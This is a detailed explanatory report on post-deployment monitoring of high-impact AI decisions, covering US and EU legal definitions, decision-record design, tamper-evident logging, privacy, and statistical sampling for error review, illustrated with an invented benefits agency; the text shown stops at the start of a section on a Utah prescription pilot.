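# Monitoring high-impact AI decisions after deployment: decision records, review samples and remedies

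## What high-impact AI decisions are and what monitoring them involves

A high-impact AI decision is one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and uses an AI system's output as a principal basis. Examples include a benefits office refusing a claim because a model scored the claimant as ineligible, a bank turning down a mortgage because of an automated credit score, and an employer's software rejecting an application before a recruiter opens it. A decision can meet this definition even if the AI system is simple or a person signs the decision letter.

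Monitoring high-impact AI decisions after deployment means checking whether they are accurate and fair and whether they do harm. Organisations commonly test an AI system before deploying it, while monitoring covers real cases and continues for as long as the system runs.

### Which decisions count

The label "high-impact" comes from US government policy. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum with the number M-25-21, set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. (Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, the White House office that oversees how agencies run.) Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these interests:

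- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information

The first four cover most of what a benefits agency, a hospital or an immigration office decides, while the last two have little to do with decisions about individuals.

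The hard part of the test is "principal basis", for which Vought gives no threshold. Under the memorandum, human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the high-impact category. If benefit refusals rest on a model's score, the use is still high-impact even when a caseworker signs each refusal. An AI tool used in a benefits process can fall outside the definition if nobody bases the decision on its output. Agencies must presume that certain purposes are high-impact, including deciding requests for federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk that visa applicants pose, diagnosing patients, and hiring or dismissing federal staff. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. But the presumption applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis, so an agency could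 argue that it does not cover its tool.

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace the category to a 2024 Biden administration memorandum, to which Friedler contributed. That memorandum had separate classes for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. The 2025 memorandum merges the two and covers largely the same systems, although OMB dropped a range of education uses from the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Friedler and Selbst also stress that no system is too simple to count. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs computes a score for its patients using logistic regression, a statistical method that long predates chatbots. The memorandum excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it would not apply to a conventional rules engine even if the engine wrongly refused thousands of people.

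The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "high-risk", and a different test. Leaving aside AI in regulated products, a system is high-risk if its intended use falls under one of eight headings, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include evaluating eligibility for public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, filtering job applications and examining visa applications. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the outcome. A system that profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their finances, health or reliability, can never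 use the exemption. The rules for these eight areas do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives their start date as 2 December 2027.

The US test depends on how an output is used in a decision, and the EU test depends on the system's intended purpose. A credit-scoring model is high-risk in the EU because its provider intends it for that use, whereas a US agency has to ask what its staff do with the output. On an ordinary reading, the EU's "materially influencing" is also a lower bar than the US's "a principal basis", since an output can influence a decision without being one of the main reasons for it. The AI Act also applies to banks and private employers, while M-25-21 applies only to federal agencies. However, the European list is narrower in some areas. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential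 Services*, places AI that checks whether a health-insurance claim is valid outside the Act's insurance entry, which covers only risk assessment and pricing. M-25-21's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes the control of health-insurance costs.

### Who runs the system, and how much it decides

Most of these decisions involve a provider, which builds or supplies the AI system, and a deployer, which uses it to make or inform decisions. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the legal definitions. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A benefits agency that buys a scoring model is a deployer. If it builds the model itself, it is also the provider. When the two are separate organisations,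 each has information the other lacks. The agency sees the claimants and their appeals, and the vendor knows what changed in the latest version.

AI's part in a decision can range from background help to making the whole decision. Vought counts the risks whether AI informs, partly automates or fully automates a decision, and includes cases in which nobody notices that a decision took place, as when software "silently declines to take an action". The European Commission gives examples from benefits that show different levels of AI involvement. Translating a claimant's application is exempt, and so is summarising medical reports if the case handler also reviews the relevant information in them. A chatbot that tells the handler the claimant's age is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the claimant's case is high-risk. Flagging a claim for a fraud check is high-risk even though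 a person then investigates, because the flag itself can lead to delay or suspension. AI has a larger role in systems that recommend an outcome to the handler, and the largest in systems that generate the decision.

The exemption for summaries rests on the assumption that handlers also read the documents being summarized. If overworked handlers stop opening the medical reports and go by the summary alone, the summary becomes a principal basis for the decision, even though the software has not changed. The deployer will learn of this only by looking at how its staff work.

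### Why testing before deployment is not enough

That is one of several ways a system can pass its tests and still go wrong in use. The problem is called drift, which is a change over time in the people, the data or the system that can invalidate earlier test results. For example, if a large employer closes, the benefits office may start to receive claims from older workers with redundancy payments, which were rare in the test data. The test data then no longer represents the claims the model handles, even though the model hasn't changed.

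Updates to an AI system can also make earlier evaluations of it misleading. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe practitioners who struggled to keep up with "rapid releases from vendors" and to check new features before they went live. New uses can have the same effect. For example, an agency might buy a tool to rank claims by urgency and later start refusing the lowest-ranked ones. Vought calls an update or new context a "significant modification" when it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, and requires agencies to keep monitoring for such changes.

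People also react to the output. Caseworkers may come to trust a score that has been right for months, or ignore one that has annoyed them, and claimants learn which answers on a form lead to a refusal. One participant in NIST's workshops called the change in how staff treat the output "interpretive drift". Laboratory tests can hardly capture it because the habits form only once the system is in daily use. Generative AI adds another difficulty, because the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

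Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' accounts and published research, but they did not measure what share of deployed systems deteriorate or how fast. An agency therefore cannot use their report to plan around a typical rate of deterioration.

### What practitioners find difficult

The NIST team began with 23 papers and expanded the set to 87 by following citations and taking suggestions. In April and May 2025 it also held three virtual workshops, with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report elsewhere gives the total as over 250. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by topic. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report concentrates on generative AI, but Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to plain scoring models too. Many benefits and credit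 systems are models of this kind.

They divide monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column below applies each to a benefits agency.

| Category | What the deployer measures | Example in a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of refusals that are wrong |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Hours in which the scoring service was down |
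| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often caseworkers overrule a recommendation |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Documents forged to fool the model |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether refusal letters give the reasons the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Whether refusals push families into debt |

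The scheme suits products with customers rather better than decisions made about people. It has no separate category for fairness between groups, and a participant's question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others is listed under large-scale impacts. The human-factors category mostly concerns users, but a benefits claimant may never use the system that decides the claim.

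Participants complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", uncertainty about which metrics to use, and having no plan for responding to anomalies. Deployers could not see inside models or third-party applications, and developers did not know how customers used their models unless the customers told them. Privacy law and commercial secrecy also make it harder to share logs. Organisations had trouble hiring experts and training existing employees, and human review did not keep up as systems grew. One participant warned that an organisation with too few AI experts risks "blind spots and overconfidence".

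The first of these gaps is probably the least serious for a benefits agency. Legislation defines who is entitled to benefits, so the agency has a standard of correctness that the operator of a general-purpose chatbot lacks. The agency still needs access to the vendor's system and enough trained people to apply that standard to real files.

### An agency with 100,000 claims

In an invented example, an agency uses AI to help decide 100,000 benefit claims a year from a larger Group A and a smaller Group B. The agency can make two kinds of error. A wrong refusal denies the benefit to someone who was entitled to it, and a wrong approval grants it to someone who was not.

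| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claimants | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Refusals | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Approvals | 65,000 | 15,000 | 80,000 |
| Refusals as a share of claimants | 18.8% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Entitled people | 64,400 | 15,000 | 79,400 |
| Wrong refusals | 625 | 375 | 1,000 |
| Wrong approvals | 1,225 | 375 | 1,600 |
| Wrong refusals as a share of refusals | 4.2% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
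| Wrong refusals as a share of entitled people | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Wrong approvals as a share of approvals | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The agency can fill in the first four rows from its own files, but it does not know the other six because nobody has established who was actually entitled.

Overall, 97.4% of the decisions are right, but this figure doesn't distinguish between errors that leave entitled people without money and errors that cost public money. Error percentages also need a stated denominator. The 1,000 claimants who were wrongly refused make up 5% of refusals but 1.3% of entitled people, and an agency that wants to look good will prefer the second figure.

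One way to compare the groups is statistical parity, which means equal rates of a given decision across groups, here refusals divided by claimants. The agency fails this test because it refuses 18.8% of claimants in one group and 25.0% in the other. Another is equal opportunity, which means equal rates of wrong refusal among the entitled members of each group. The agency fails this too, because an entitled person in Group B is about two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in Group A.

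The agency can compute statistical parity today, using every claim, without re-deciding any. But this measure does not account for the possibility that the groups may differ in entitlement. In Group A 19.5% of claimants are not entitled, and in Group B 25%, so a system that made no mistakes would still refuse Group B more often. Group B's actual refusal rate is the same as the error-free rate because its 375 wrong refusals and 375 wrong approvals cancel out, so nobody could detect these errors from that rate alone. Equal opportunity does take into account the 375 people wrongly refused, but measuring it requires finding out who was entitled.

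The same table can show drift. Suppose that Group B grows from 20,000 claimants to 40,000 while the total stays at 100,000, and that the unchanged model treats each group exactly as before. Wrong refusals then rise by over a fifth, from 1,000 to about 1,220, and their share of all refusals rises from 5% to 5.7%.

### From the record to the remedy

Monitoring means estimating the six unknown rows and acting on the result. It starts with a decision record, the logged data someone needs to reconstruct and check one decision later. The agency then selects a review sample, because checking all 100,000 claims at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours. Reviewers judge whether each sampled decision was correct, sometimes with an AI grader, a model that judges decisions in place of people or alongside them. The agency uses their verdicts to estimate error rates for all its claims, within a margin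 of uncertainty. If an estimate crosses a limit the agency set beforehand, an alarm should reach someone with the power to change or stop the system.

A fault early in this chain undermines the later steps. If the record omits the model version, for example, reviewers may find a cluster of wrong refusals but be unable to tell whether an update caused them.

The last step is to correct the system and the decisions it has already affected. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 of the 20,000 refusals and find 50 wrong. The agency then has good evidence that about 1,000 people are not getting money they are owed, but it has identified only 50 of them.

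## What the record of each decision should contain

The record of each decision should show what information the system had, what it produced, what the caseworker did with the output and what happened to the claimant afterwards. It should be detailed enough for someone who has never seen the case to reconstruct the decision. When an agency discovers that it refused someone wrongly, it has to find out why, often months later, when the caseworker no longer remembers the claim and the record may be the only evidence left.

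### A complete record for one refused claim

Suppose that the benefits agency pays people whose income is at most €1,500 a month, not counting one-off payments. Its model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the claimant is less likely to be entitled, and recommends refusal at 0.70 or above. This is the full record of one refusal:

| Field | Entry for this claim | Question it answers later |
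|---|---|---|
| Case identifier and time | Claim 048213; model run on 3 March 2026 at 10:14 | Which decision is this, and what else was happening in the system at the time? |
| Inputs and their source | Income of €1,720, from the employer payroll feed on 2 March; household of one, from the claim form; two payslips from the claimant | Did the system have the right facts? |
| Model version, threshold and settings | Version 4.2; refusal at 0.70 or above | Which configuration produced the output? |
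| Output and stated reason | Score of 0.81; recommendation to refuse; "income above limit" | What did the system recommend, and on what stated ground? |
| What the caseworker saw, did and changed, and for how long | Caseworker 17 saw the score and the reason, did not open the payslips, changed nothing and took 48 seconds | Did a person check the recommendation? |
| Final decision and notice | Refusal on 3 March; letter on 4 March giving income as the reason | What did the agency do, and what did it tell the claimant? |
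| Chance of selection for review | 8%; not in the sample | How many refusals would this one stand for in an estimate? |
| Appeal and outcome | Appeal on 27 March; reversal on 12 May, because €310 of the income was a one-off payment | Was the decision wrong, and how did anyone find out? |

The record should list the threshold separately because the agency can change it without changing the model. At a threshold of 0.85, version 4.2 would not have recommended refusing this claim. The stated reason and the letter also need separate entries, since a caseworker may send a letter with a different reason from the one on the screen. The agency needs to record the same fields for approvals, or it will have no way to investigate its 1,600 wrong approvals.

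### What goes wrong when a field is missing

Suppose the record held only a link to the payroll database, not the inputs, and the employer corrected the entry to €1,410 in April. A reviewer who followed the link in June would see an income below the limit and a recommendation to refuse because the income was above it, and would reasonably blame the model. The stored figure of €1,720 shows that the model received the wrong income. The agency should then repair the payroll feed, because retraining the model would not fix the error.

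If the record includes the inputs but not the row about the caseworker, the refusal looks the same as one that followed twenty minutes with the payslips. The agency can then no longer check whether its staff examine claims or just pass on the model's recommendations. Time is a rough measure, since Caseworker 17 may have read the payslips the day before, and staff who know about the timer can leave a file open without reading it. But if the typical refusal takes under a minute and nobody opens the documents, the agency has good reason to doubt that anyone is checking the claims.

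The agency needs each claim's chance of selection for review when it combines the results of many reviews. Suppose it reviews 4% of refusals in Group A and 8% in Group B, to learn more about the smaller group. At the true error rates, it would find on average 25 wrong refusals in 600 reviews in Group A and 30 in 400 in Group B. Each wrong refusal found in Group A represents 1/0.04 = 25 refusals, and each one in Group B represents 1/0.08 = 12.5. The estimate is therefore 25 × 25 + 30 × 12.5 = 1,000 wrong refusals, which is the true total. An analyst without the selection chances would apply the overall rate of 55 errors in 1,000 reviews to all 20,000 refusals and get 1,100.

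### Recording the process around the model

Much of this record concerns people and paperwork rather than the model. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) makes the general case for this, drawing on English administrative law. Under that law, courts generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process rather than whether the outcome was right. For example, officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant or factually inaccurate. A reviewer can check this without understanding how the model works internally, by looking at the factors its designers chose, the input data and the output that the caseworker relied on. On claim 048213, the inputs and the appeal outcome together are enough to establish that the model used a payment that the rules exclude.

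Cobbe and colleagues call a process "reviewable" if the organisation keeps suitable records at every stage. They divide the process into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and twelve steps, from procurement to disclosure. Most of those steps are the same for every claim, so the agency can keep one file on how it bought, trained and tested version 4.2, which a reviewer can find using the version number in each decision record.

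Cobbe and colleagues also stress that organisations must record what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. The agency's manual may tell caseworkers to open the payslips before refusing a claim, but only a log of opened documents can establish whether they do. Organisations often fail to keep such records because nobody realises they will matter, which the paper calls "unwitting opacity". Recording everything is also a mistake, since reviewers then have too much to search. Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them.

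The paper offers a framework. It doesn't prescribe particular fields or test whether reviewable systems make fewer errors. Proportionality is also hard to judge in advance, because nobody knows yet which claims will go wrong. Monitoring also has to check more than a court usually does. An agency can follow every procedure and still refuse someone who was entitled, so the record needs evidence about the claimant's circumstances, such as the payslips, as well as about the process.

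### An audit that lacked the records it needed

A recent audit in Barcelona shows how much an organisation can fail to learn about its own process when it does not log the human steps. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. An employer submits a vacancy, and an analyst at the agency turns it into keywords and filters. The analyst then searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, reads the profiles it returns and draws up a shortlist for the employer, who makes the final choice. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing firm Eticas, divided this process into seven stages. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

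Overall, men and women seemed to do about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger differences appeared in who reached the shortlist for particular kinds of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
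| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

US guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, but neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a threshold. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same years, and the audit could not determine whether the process had become fairer or just more competitive. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.51%, against 11.89% for men, but there were only 285 entries for them.

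People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's active workforce, but none appeared in the data. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, and nobody recorded which filters they used. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not tell whether older people had never registered, whether analysts or employers had screened them out, or whether someone had removed them while preparing the dataset. A log of the filters used in each search would at least have shown whether analysts filtered by age.

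The audit also lacked the analysts' keywords, so it could not compare how different analysts searched. The vendor kept its matching rules private and the agency had no record of the profiles that each search left out, so nobody could check whether the platform favoured some groups. Without data on candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, the audit could not compare men and women with similar backgrounds. It could therefore document disparities but not establish how far they came from the pool of candidates, the platform or the analysts. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts decide which vacancies to match them to, but differences in experience could still account for some of it.

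Barcelona Activa did not systematically record what happened after it sent off a shortlist, so the audit's near-equal hiring result probably rests on incomplete data. Galdón-Clavell also reports that 24.0% of records lack gender information, but elsewhere counts more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women, together nearly the whole dataset. The two figures presumably count different things.

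### What language models add

If the benefits agency replaced its scoring model with a language model that reads the whole claim and writes a recommendation, it would have to record more. The output depends on the prompt, which contains the agency's standing instructions as well as the claimant's details, so the record must include the full text the model received. Many such systems also search a library of guidance and add the passages they find to the prompt. If the search returned an outdated page that counted one-off payments as income, a reviewer would need that version of the page to explain the refusal. The model may also call other software, such as to query the payroll database. The record must include every call and response, including errors, because a model can still write a fluent recommendation after a query fails.

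The same prompt can produce different outputs. Even with randomness set to zero, small numerical differences on the provider's computers can change the output. The agency therefore cannot recover a lost recommendation by running the model again, and has to save the text when it is produced, along with the settings that control randomness. Running the model again is still a useful check. If it recommends refusal in only 13 of 20 runs on the same claim, the original refusal was partly a matter of chance, and the agency should find out how many other claims are like that.

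Providers can also change a model without changing its name. An agency should use a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one, and log any version identifier returned with each response. It can also run the same 200 old claims through the system every night and keep the results. If the recommendations shift suddenly, the agency will know that something has changed, though not what. Once a provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can run it again, so the agency will have only the text it saved.

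Different organizations often hold these pieces. The agency may hold the prompt, while one supplier runs the document search and another runs the model. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges in monitoring AI systems. The usual solution is to attach the same reference number to every step of a claim so that staff can put the pieces together later. Reviewers should be careful with the reasons a language model writes, because the saved text is good evidence of what the caseworker read but weak evidence of what produced the recommendation.

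### The coming international standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a standard for logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is developing in parallel as a European standard. In the draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Events can include a model producing an output or a user overriding one. Organisations choose which events to log according to risk and must justify the choice in their technical documentation.

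A log like this could cover the first half of the record for claim 048213, but an agency would have to plan how to record the rest. If it logged only overrides, for instance, it would have no entry for a caseworker who accepted a recommendation after 48 seconds. The chance of selection and the result of an appeal arise outside the AI system, so the agency would have to add them. It is probably true that, according to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, but a field that the agency adds in June will not help with a claim from March.

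National standards bodies voted on the draft standard between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. A Luxembourg government data sheet from July still lists it as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, has put 2026 in the standard's number but also lists it as a project (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European version is due to be published in June 2027.

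A companion draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), links logging to the EU's AI Act. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct, from automatic logs, enough about how a system was functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A benefits model could meet both conditions and still wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. This is useful for decisions that nobody notices, because it would include a claim that the software leaves in a queue.

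### Showing whether someone has altered a record

People have a motive to alter records of mistakes. After an appeal succeeds, for example, a manager might want to change the recorded review time from 48 seconds to 12 minutes. Append-only storage makes this harder, because the software lets users add entries but not edit or delete them. When the appeals office reverses a refusal, it adds a new entry that refers to the old one. An administrator with enough access can still bypass the software, so the agency also needs a way to detect changes.

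Chained hashes provide one. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short value, and changing even one character of the record produces a different value. The agency computes the hash of each record together with the hash of the record before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the record, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous hash and $H$ is the hash function. If the manager edits record 500, its hash no longer matches the stored one. Replacing the stored hash creates a mismatch at record 501, and so on to the end of the chain. Someone who controls the whole system can recompute every later hash in very little time. To guard against this, the agency can send the latest hash each night to an outside body, such as a national audit office. The manager's rewritten chain then won't match the audit office's copy.

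This shows that someone changed a record after the last deposit with the audit office, but not who changed it, and recovering the original text requires a backup. The method cannot detect edits made before that night's deposit, or entries that were false from the start, such as a review time that a caseworker inflated by leaving the file open. It also cannot detect decisions that never entered the log. To find those, the agency has to compare the log with an independent count. If the post room registered 100,000 claims and the log covers 99,200, someone should look for the other 800.

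### Keeping records without exposing claimants

Errors can take years to come to light, which is a reason to keep records for a long time. Where harm is irreversible, the companion draft from CEN requires providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The law sets minimum periods for some systems, but an agency may need its records for longer to find everyone affected by an old fault.

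Ten years of records would describe the finances and households of up to a million claimants. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could harm people if they leak, especially those who are already vulnerable, and that police or the people who run surveillance programmes may take an interest in them. The agency might also be tempted to search the records for signs of benefit fraud, although it collected them to check its own decisions.

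The hardest decision is whether to record sensitive characteristics. A caseworker who can see a claimant's group may treat the claimant differently. But if the record omits the group, the agency cannot compare wrong refusals between Groups A and B, and any existing discrimination would stay hidden.

The usual reply is to separate the data. The decision log identifies each claimant by a random code, while names are kept in a second store and group membership in a third. Caseworkers cannot open the third store, and an analyst needs approval to combine it with the log. Cobbe and colleagues add that the organisation should record who looks at the data and what they do with it. Other fields can also reveal group membership. With the review rates above, anyone who sees an 8% chance of selection can tell that the claimant belongs to Group B, so the selection chance has to go into the third store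 too.

Deleting a record can also break the chain of hashes. A common solution is to build the chain from hashes of the records and store the records separately. The agency can then delete a record and leave its hash in place. It should add a long random value to each record before hashing it and delete that value along with the record. Otherwise someone could guess the record's likely contents, hash each guess and look for a match.

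Separation reduces the number of people who can misuse the records, but it does not protect claimants from a court order or from an insider with access to all three stores. Deleting the link between codes and names protects claimants better, although an exact income and date may still identify some people. After that, the agency could still count the wrong refusals in its old records, but it could no longer contact the people it owes money.

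## How to choose which decisions to review

Suppose the agency can review 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions a year. How it chooses them limits what it can learn. Picking the decisions most likely to be wrong is a good way to find people who are owed money, but the resulting sample may be useless for estimating how many more there are.

### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, here 1%. Apart from chance variation, the sample resembles the whole caseload, even in ways nobody thought to measure. It would contain about 200 refusals and 800 approvals. At the true error rates, reviewers would find on average 10 wrong refusals and 16 wrong approvals, together 2.6% of the sample.

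The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate because of chance. For an error rate $p$ estimated from $n$ reviews, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the overall error rate. But only about 200 of the reviews concern refusals, so the standard error for the refusal error rate is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 200}$, or about 1.5 points. Roughly 95% of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, so the agency could easily get any figure from 2% to 8%, and estimate that anywhere from 400 to 1,600 people were wrongly refused.

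A stratified sample avoids leaving the number of refusals to chance. The agency divides its decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If it reviews 500 refusals and 500 approvals, the standard errors change as follows:

| Error rate | Simple random sample of 1,000 | 500 refusals and 500 approvals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Among refusals | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
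| Among approvals | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Overall | 0.50 points | 0.54 points |

The range for refusals narrows to between 3% and 7%. To get an overall rate, the agency has to recombine the two results, because refusals make up half of this sample but only a fifth of its decisions. Reviewers would find about 25 wrong refusals and 10 wrong approvals, which is 3.5% of the sample. Weighting each rate by its share of all decisions gives the right answer:

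$$0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 2.6\%$$

The equal split makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, which an agency should accept if its main worry is entitled people going without money. If it only has to publish a single overall figure, a simple random sample would be better.

The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on how many decisions are reviewed, and very little on what share of the total they make up. Estimating the error rate among refusals to within one point either way takes about 1,800 reviews, whether the agency refuses 200,000 people a year or 2 million. The same precision is harder for small organisations to reach, because a local office with 2,000 refusals would have to check nearly half of them. Halving the standard error takes four times as many reviews.

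### Samples aimed at likely mistakes

The agency can often guess which decisions are more likely to be wrong. It might flag every refusal that a caseworker made in under a minute without opening the payslips. Suppose this rule flags 4,000 of the 20,000 refusals, including 600 of the 1,000 wrong ones. The error rate is then 15% among flagged refusals and 2.5% among the rest.

If the agency spent all 500 of its refusal reviews on flagged claims, it would find about 75 wrong refusals, three times as many as in a random sample. But it could not estimate the overall error rate, because unflagged claims had no chance of selection. If it applied the 15% error rate among flagged claims to all refusals, it would estimate 3,000 wrong ones. If it assumed that every wrong refusal was flagged, it would estimate 600. The true figure is 1,000. The agency would also miss any new kind of mistake that its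 rule does not flag, and if it used the mistakes it found to refine the rule, it would keep reviewing the same kinds of claims.

Samples of disputed decisions have the same flaw. Claimants who appeal differ from those who don't, and hardly anyone appeals a decision that gives them money they aren't owed, so the sample would include almost no wrong approvals.

The agency can still favour risky claims if it gives every claim some chance of selection and records what that chance was. It then weights each mistake by the inverse of its selection chance, as in the earlier example with Groups A and B. In general form, the estimated number of wrong decisions is

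$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the sample, $\pi_i$ is the chance that decision $i$ was selected, and $y_i$ is 1 if reviewers find the decision wrong and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call the formula the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A wrong decision with a 1-in-160 chance of selection is missing from most samples but counts as 160 when it appears, so over many samples it counts on average as one. For the 500 refusals and 500 approvals, the formula gives $25 \times 40 + 10 \times 160 = 2{,}600$ wrong decisions, or 2.6% again.

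How strongly to favour the flagged claims depends on what the agency wants. These are four ways to spend 500 reviews on refusals:

| Design | Flagged claims reviewed | Other claims reviewed | Wrong refusals found, on average | Estimated total of wrong refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Random | about 100 | about 400 | 25 | 1,000, standard error 195 |
| Mild targeting | 180 | 320 | 35 | 1,000, standard error 176 |
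| Strong targeting | 400 | 100 | 62.5 | 1,000, standard error 260 |
| Flagged only | 500 | 0 | 75 | No valid estimate |

In this example, mild targeting finds more mistakes than random selection and gives a steadier estimate of the total. Strong targeting finds many more mistakes, but its estimate is erratic because it depends on a handful of unflagged cases. Two wrong refusals among the unflagged claims in the sample add 320 to the estimated total, and three add 480. The best split depends on error rates that the agency doesn't know at the start, so it would be sensible to begin close to random selection and shift reviews towards the flagged claims once there is evidence that the flags work.

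### Harms too rare to appear in a sample

Some errors are rare but very damaging. For example, the system might confuse two claimants with the same name and date of birth, and stop the wrong person's payments. If this happens in 1 claim in 1,000, and the system handles 100,000 claims a year, it affects 100 people a year. Yet a random sample of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing no such case.

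A clean sample does put a limit on how common the harm can be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding no cases in $n$ reviews is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the "rule of three", if the agency finds no cases in 1,000 reviews, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, which still allows for up to 300 people a year. If reviewers find one case, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of reviews.

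The rule assumes that the sample is random, that the system did not change during the reviews and that reviewers recognise the harm when they see it. If they miss half the cases, the bound doubles. Random sampling also takes a lot of work when the harm is rare. To establish that fewer than 10 people a year suffer a mix-up, the agency would need about 30,000 reviews that find none, or 15,000 hours of work. It would do better to search all its records for claimants who share a name and date of birth and check every one, although such a search works only for harms that someone has already thought of.

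### Reviewing less as evidence accumulates

A new system has no track record, so an organisation may want to review every decision at first and fewer later. Factories have long taken this approach to inspection. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed acceptance sampling, in which a buyer tests a random sample from a batch and accepts the whole batch if the number of defects is at or below a set limit. Later military standards added rules for testing more after rejected batches and less after a long run of accepted ones.

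In 1943 Dodge published an inspection plan for continuous production that closely resembles staged review of AI decisions. Inspectors check every item until they have seen a set number in a row without a defect. They then check only a random fraction, and return to checking everything as soon as they find a defect. The share of items they check therefore rises with the defect rate. With a required run of 100 and a fraction of 10%, inspectors would check about 15% of items in the long run if 0.5% were defective, and about 61% if 2.6% were.

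Reviewing decisions about people differs from inspecting factory parts in two important ways. A review after the event finds mistakes that have already affected someone, whereas a factory can usually replace a bad part before anyone uses it. Qualified people also often disagree about a claim or a treatment, while inspectors can generally agree on whether a part is defective. Because of this disagreement, a rule that requires a run of decisions with no errors before reviewers can check fewer of them might never be satisfied.

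### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

A US pilot program has applied staged review to medical decisions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI system issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults in Utah. The state agreed to relax its rules for 12 months.

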